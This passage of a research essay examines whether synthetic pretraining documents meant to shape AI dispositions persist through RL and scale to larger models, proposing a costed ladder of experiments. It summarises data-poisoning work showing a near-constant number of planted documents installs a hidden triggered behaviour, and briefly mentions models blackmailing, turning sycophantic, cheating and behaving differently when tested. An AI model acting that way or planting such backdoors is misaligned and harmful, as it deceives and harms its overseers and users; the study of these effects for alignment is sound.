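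The best evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds for each configuration. The same small number of documents was about equally effective at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The result also held when they varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size, so it does not depend on larger models learning just enough faster to offset the dilution.

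A hidden behaviour of this kind is an unusually easy case, though. It depends on a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts the lesson. Ordinary text is full of material about how AI systems behave. Let c be the fraction of ordinary text that bears on the disposition. The intervention's share of the relevant text is then

D / (D + c × T)

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, c is zero and the share is 100% at any corpus size. If c is 0.1%, 500 million synthetic tokens make up 91% of the relevant text in a 50-billion-token corpus but only 3% in a 15-trillion-token one. Reaching 91% in the larger corpus would take 150 billion synthetic tokens. If models respond to the share of relevant text, this would explain why a fixed number of synthetic tokens is enough for a trigger but not for a disposition. It would also mean that experiments with invented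 material, such as the Dispatch Charter or O'Brien and colleagues' token, underestimate the dose needed for real values.

There is little evidence on the other side. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version, with the misaligned version making up 32.5% to 100% of the data. After alignment training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrow misaligned examples and measured how far the misalignment spread. It spread further when the misaligned share of pretraining data had been larger for a hard task, but the share made little difference for an easy one. Because every run had the same number of pretraining steps, the number of misaligned examples rose with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

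Souly and colleagues also found that the hidden behaviour slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the documents, even though all the mixtures had worked almost perfectly at first. They had too few cases to explain this pattern. A dose large enough to install a behaviour may still be too small to make it last, and the two thresholds may grow differently with scale.

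Inserting documents late would make the problem much smaller, because one per cent of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining stage is only a billion tokens. But researchers still want to find out whether the effects of documents inserted at that stage persist as well as the effects of those inserted earlier.

### Comparisons across model sizes

Baines and colleagues varied both model size and the number of midtraining tokens in their Dispatch experiment. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect at 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model chose the Charter's crew 43 points more often than its control did. At 190 million tokens, the gap was 32 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 53 points for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters.

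These results fit a threshold between 4 and 12 billion parameters better than steady growth with size. GLM is a weak test of growth because it belongs to a different model family and uses only about 12 billion of its parameters per token. The threshold may also reflect ability, since a model that can't reliably compare crews by skill, specialty and past voyages can't act on a preference for doing so. Training the smallest model directly on examples that follow the Charter would show whether it can make these comparisons. If it can't, its result is weak evidence about whether small models acquire dispositions.

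In the larger models, dose mattered less than the mix of fine-tuning examples. A developer training at frontier scale who can make only one improvement might therefore do better to look for contradictory examples in the post-training data than to generate more documents.

Other comparisons show no consistent trend with scale. The advantage of early data in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was much larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, though the larger model also had more training. OpenAI's differences on multiple-choice questions were smaller than those in the original 6.9-billion-parameter models. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion. Because their tests included RL, this result is the most relevant evidence against extrapolating from two model sizes. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' work as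 a sign that pretraining's influence grows with model size and data, but they say it is unknown how safety interventions scale.

### Following pretraining choices into RL

Two studies of reasoning show how an experiment could follow many base models through RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because small models can play it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them SFT on written-out lines of play, then trained them with RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Their main comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

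The results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

where R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt and C is the compute spent on RL. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL, C_ref, and depends on the pretraining loss L. The second term is the speed of improvement, which depends on model size N and pretraining tokens T. Pretraining loss put the models in almost exactly the right order after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest. More pretraining tokens also meant faster improvement. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and ran RL from 14 checkpoints.

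Some evidence suggests that the relationship between pretraining loss and RL performance also holds in commercial models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that lowering the coding model's pretraining loss improved its later performance in RL.

Differences in learning speed make it harder to compare persistence across model sizes. If larger or longer-pretrained models change more per unit of RL compute, the same amount of RL is a stronger treatment for them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains from size levelled off, and a 32-billion-parameter model initially beat the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute because it could take more training steps. Researchers who compare sizes should therefore report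 persistence at equal improvement in reward as well as at equal numbers of steps.

Shen and colleagues also looked at individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. An intervention that works by making a bad strategy rare may be more likely to persist through RL on easy problems than on hard ones, and frontier RL includes many more hard ones.

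Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL from intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. They then tried two ways to increase the gain from RL on harder problems. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. This suggests that the content of early data can affect RL more than a fourfold increase in model size does, although the added text also made that pretraining run 20% longer.

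Some of the study's earliest checkpoints improved with one RL seed but not with another, and the reported scores leave out the failures. Omitting them is reasonable in a study of what RL can achieve, but in a persistence experiment near the threshold where RL starts to work, it could create a difference between arms or hide one.

Both studies measure what RL rewards. Training pushes such a score upwards, so there is good reason to expect a smooth curve. There is much less reason to expect one for a disposition that isn't directly rewarded, and whether it strengthens or weakens could depend on which behaviours happen to accompany success.

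### What small runs can predict

Developers already use small models to choose pretraining data for large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at the largest size. The share of pairs for which this held, called decision accuracy, was about 80% for models of 150 million parameters, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

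An error rate of one in five is acceptable to a developer who makes many such choices, but less so for a single claim about safety. The largest models also used only about 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones, and the increase to a frontier model is much larger. On the other hand, many of the 25 texts gave similar results, which made them harder to rank. A set of documents that cuts misaligned choices from 45% to 9% should be easier to rank than two similar collections of web pages.

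Predictability varied greatly between tests. Small models could rank the texts for an easy science test with a hundred-thousandth of the compute that some other tests needed. For a test of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the researchers used partly trained models of the full size. Magnusson and colleagues attribute part of this variation to noise and spread. A test is predictable when repeated runs give similar scores and different texts give different scores. Researchers could check both properties for a disposition before relying on small models, though the measurements of variation between runs suggest that many dispositions will have noisy scores.

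The small models made better predictions on several tests when the researchers used a finer measure, the probability of the correct answer, instead of checking only whether that answer came first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise describes accuracy at small scale as noisy or no better than chance. For a disposition, the equivalent measure is the probability the model assigns to the misaligned action. This is harder to calculate after RL because it depends on the reasoning that comes before the action. In chess, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 lines of reasoning for each position and averaged the move probabilities over them. The same method could work for a choice between two described actions.

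Small runs can also mislead for reasons other than noise. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web text, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

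change in test loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × h

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how much a step on the training data helps on the test data, and h measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose text A has a = 1 and h = 20, while text B has a = 0.8 and h = 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0076. At 0.05, A lowers it by 0.025 and B by 0.030, so raising the learning rate reverses their order.

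Their remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate, which leaves only the first term. Across 23 text datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model to more than 0.95. The remedy may work for the document stage of a persistence experiment, but it would be a mistake in the RL stage, where a very low learning rate would hardly change the model and any intervention would seem to persist. It is safer to repeat the small RL experiment at two or three realistic learning rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

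Even a perfect ranking would show only which arm behaves better after RL, while calculating a persistence ratio also requires the size of the gap between arms before and after RL. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict scores by fitting curves to results from several model sizes, but none of their eight methods chose between texts more efficiently than ranking them at one size.

### How much RL frontier models get

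The first reasoning models used very little RL. *How well does RL scale* puts their total training compute at about 1.01 times that of the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo treats the Grok figure as further evidence that companies increasingly improve their models after pretraining.

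The balance had reversed in at least one commercial model, Composer 2.5, where 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL. That figure includes continued pretraining, so the share for RL alone is lower. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes RL on real user interactions, with improved versions of Composer released several times a day. A model trained this way has no final RL checkpoint at which to measure persistence.

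Published figures for RL's share of training compute are hard to compare because some are measured in operations and others in GPU hours. In estimates on the site of the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, a GPU hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU hour of pretraining. RL for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took 9% as many GPU hours as pretraining, which would be about 4.5% as many operations at that ratio.

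The amount of RL can also differ greatly within one model family. Morrison and colleagues report that the RL trainer processed 33 times as many tokens for that reasoning model as for the ordinary chat version. The chat version's separate post-training took about 7,100 GPU hours, compared with 96,600 for the reasoning model. A team with limited compute would naturally copy the smaller recipe and so test the intervention against far less RL.

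Most experiments on dispositions use less RL than commercial models receive. Baines and colleagues ran up to 768 RL steps. If each step used 2,560 responses, as in *PRIOR*, that would be about 2 million responses, compared with more than 100 million in the run Reflection described.

However, the amount of compute spent on RL may be a poor guide to its influence on the final model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. A long task that ends in a pass or a fail gives the model at most one bit after perhaps a million generated tokens, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. By this measure, even an RL stage that used more compute than pretraining would supply a tiny fraction of the information in the final model.

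That is a reason to expect pretrained knowledge to survive, but not necessarily dispositions, because choosing between two characters that a model can already play takes little information. Soubki and colleagues' small model became almost completely sycophantic within 100 updates, and 60 steps of RL overrode most of the constitution training in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. The direction and consistency of the rewards probably matter more than RL's share of the compute.

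### The case for and against transfer

The best reason to expect results from small models to transfer is that some already have. Training on constitutional documents, or on documents about well-behaved AI, reduced blackmail in three sets of models from different companies, with different sizes and different later training. The relationship between pretraining loss and performance after RL appeared in chess, mathematics and apparently a commercial coding model. Larger models also tend to be better at applying a principle to situations that no document describes, which is where the small models were weakest.

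The argument against extrapolating from small models is that dispositions depend on thresholds. The Dispatch documents had no effect on models below a certain size. RL never finds a rare cheat if it draws too few samples, and a model too weak to recognise a test can't behave differently in one. A smooth trend on one side of such a threshold doesn't show what happens on the other. RL can also favour different behaviours at different model sizes, as when 150-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models with the same pretraining data settled on different styles of mathematical answer.

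The first argument is stronger for the direction of an effect on a familiar kind of test. If pretraining documents reduce blackmail in models of several sizes, a developer can reasonably expect them not to increase it in the next model. The second argument is stronger for misbehaviour that small models can't manage. It is also stronger for the persistence ratio, so a ratio of 60% from a seven-billion-parameter model is not yet an estimate for a frontier model.

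### A ladder of experiments

Researchers would get a better estimate from a ladder, a series of matched experiments at increasing model sizes. They would fit a trend to the results from the smaller models and use it to predict the result for the largest. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pretraining a four-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter, costs about $26,000. At that ratio, doubling the model's size quadruples the cost.

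Each rung would have a control, an arm in which documents make up 1% of the text, and an arm with a fixed 0.8 billion tokens of documents. The two doses are equal on the lowest rung and differ more on each higher rung, so researchers can separate the effect of the documents' share of the text from the effect of their total number of tokens.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Documents at 1% | Fixed dose | Cost per run | Runs |
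|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | $1,600 | 6 |
| 1 billion, trained longer | 320 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.8 billion | $6,500 | 9 |
| 2 billion | 160 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.8 billion | $6,500 | 9 |
| 4 billion | 320 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.8 billion | $26,000 | 9 |
| 8 billion, for the prediction | 640 billion | 6.4 billion | 0.8 billion | $104,000 | 3 |

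The smaller models would cost about $360,000 to pretrain with three seeds per arm, and the three largest about $310,000. The longer run at one billion parameters is important because without it, every larger model would also have more pretraining text, and researchers couldn't tell whether model size or dilution had changed the documents' effect.

All the models would then go through the same SFT and RL. Researchers can test several RL lengths in a single run by saving the model after, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 updates. To test the effect of task variety, they would repeat the RL with a broad mix of tasks instead of mathematics alone. RL may well use more compute than pretraining for the smaller models, since Shen and colleagues needed about 160 GPU hours to run 2,000 steps on a chess model with only 50 million parameters.

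Let G be the gap between a treated arm and its control after RL, in log-odds. A simple trend is

G = k + b × log N + d × (log D − γ × log T) + e × log C

where N is model size, D the tokens of documents, T all pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. The exponent γ has the same meaning as in the dose formula, and researchers estimate it along with k, b, d and e. A negative e would mean that the effect keeps eroding as RL continues. Fitting the same equation to the gap before RL would show whether size changes what the documents teach or what RL does to it.

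The straight line in log C is a local approximation. Shen and colleagues used one because most of their RL runs ended before performance levelled off, and their estimates became unreliable on easy puzzles where performance had levelled off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* instead fits an S-shaped curve with an upper limit, and uses short runs to predict the reward in longer ones. A gap between arms could follow a similar curve, or rise and then fall, so researchers should plot the points before trusting any formula.

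Researchers should also choose a behaviour that models of every size in the study can carry out, and confirm this with a positive control at each size. If the one-billion-parameter model can't cheat even after training on examples of cheating, they should exclude its low rate of cheating from the fit.

Before training the largest models, the team should publish a predicted gap, with a range wide enough to allow for variation between runs, and a naive prediction that the gap will be the same as at four billion parameters. Suppose the gaps at the three smaller sizes are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The trend predicts 1.4 and the naive rule predicts 1.2. A measured gap of 1.35 would favour the trend only slightly, and with one run per arm it probably couldn't separate the two. A gap of −0.3 would be much more informative, because it would suggest a threshold between the last two sizes.

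Even if the prediction is correct, the ladder ends far below frontier scale. Its top rung uses 64 times as much pretraining compute as its bottom rung, and the illustrative frontier model in the cost comparison needs nearly 800 times as much as the top rung. Late insertion into large open base models could extend the ladder, provided that researchers compare late insertion with full pretraining at one of the lower rungs.

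Removing parts of the larger models might make RL on them affordable. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, only some of which process each token. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) removed some of the experts before RL. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut the cost of a training step by a factor of 33 while preserving the main trends in reward and in drift from the starting model. Removing experts could also remove some of what the model learned from the documents, so researchers would need to confirm that the gap between arms remains before they start RL.

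Experiments at frontier scale will probably depend on the companies that train frontier models. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. A company that inserts its documents in midtraining already has the checkpoint from which a control would start. It would have to pay for one more midtraining and post-training run, and could then test a prediction that outside researchers had published in advance.
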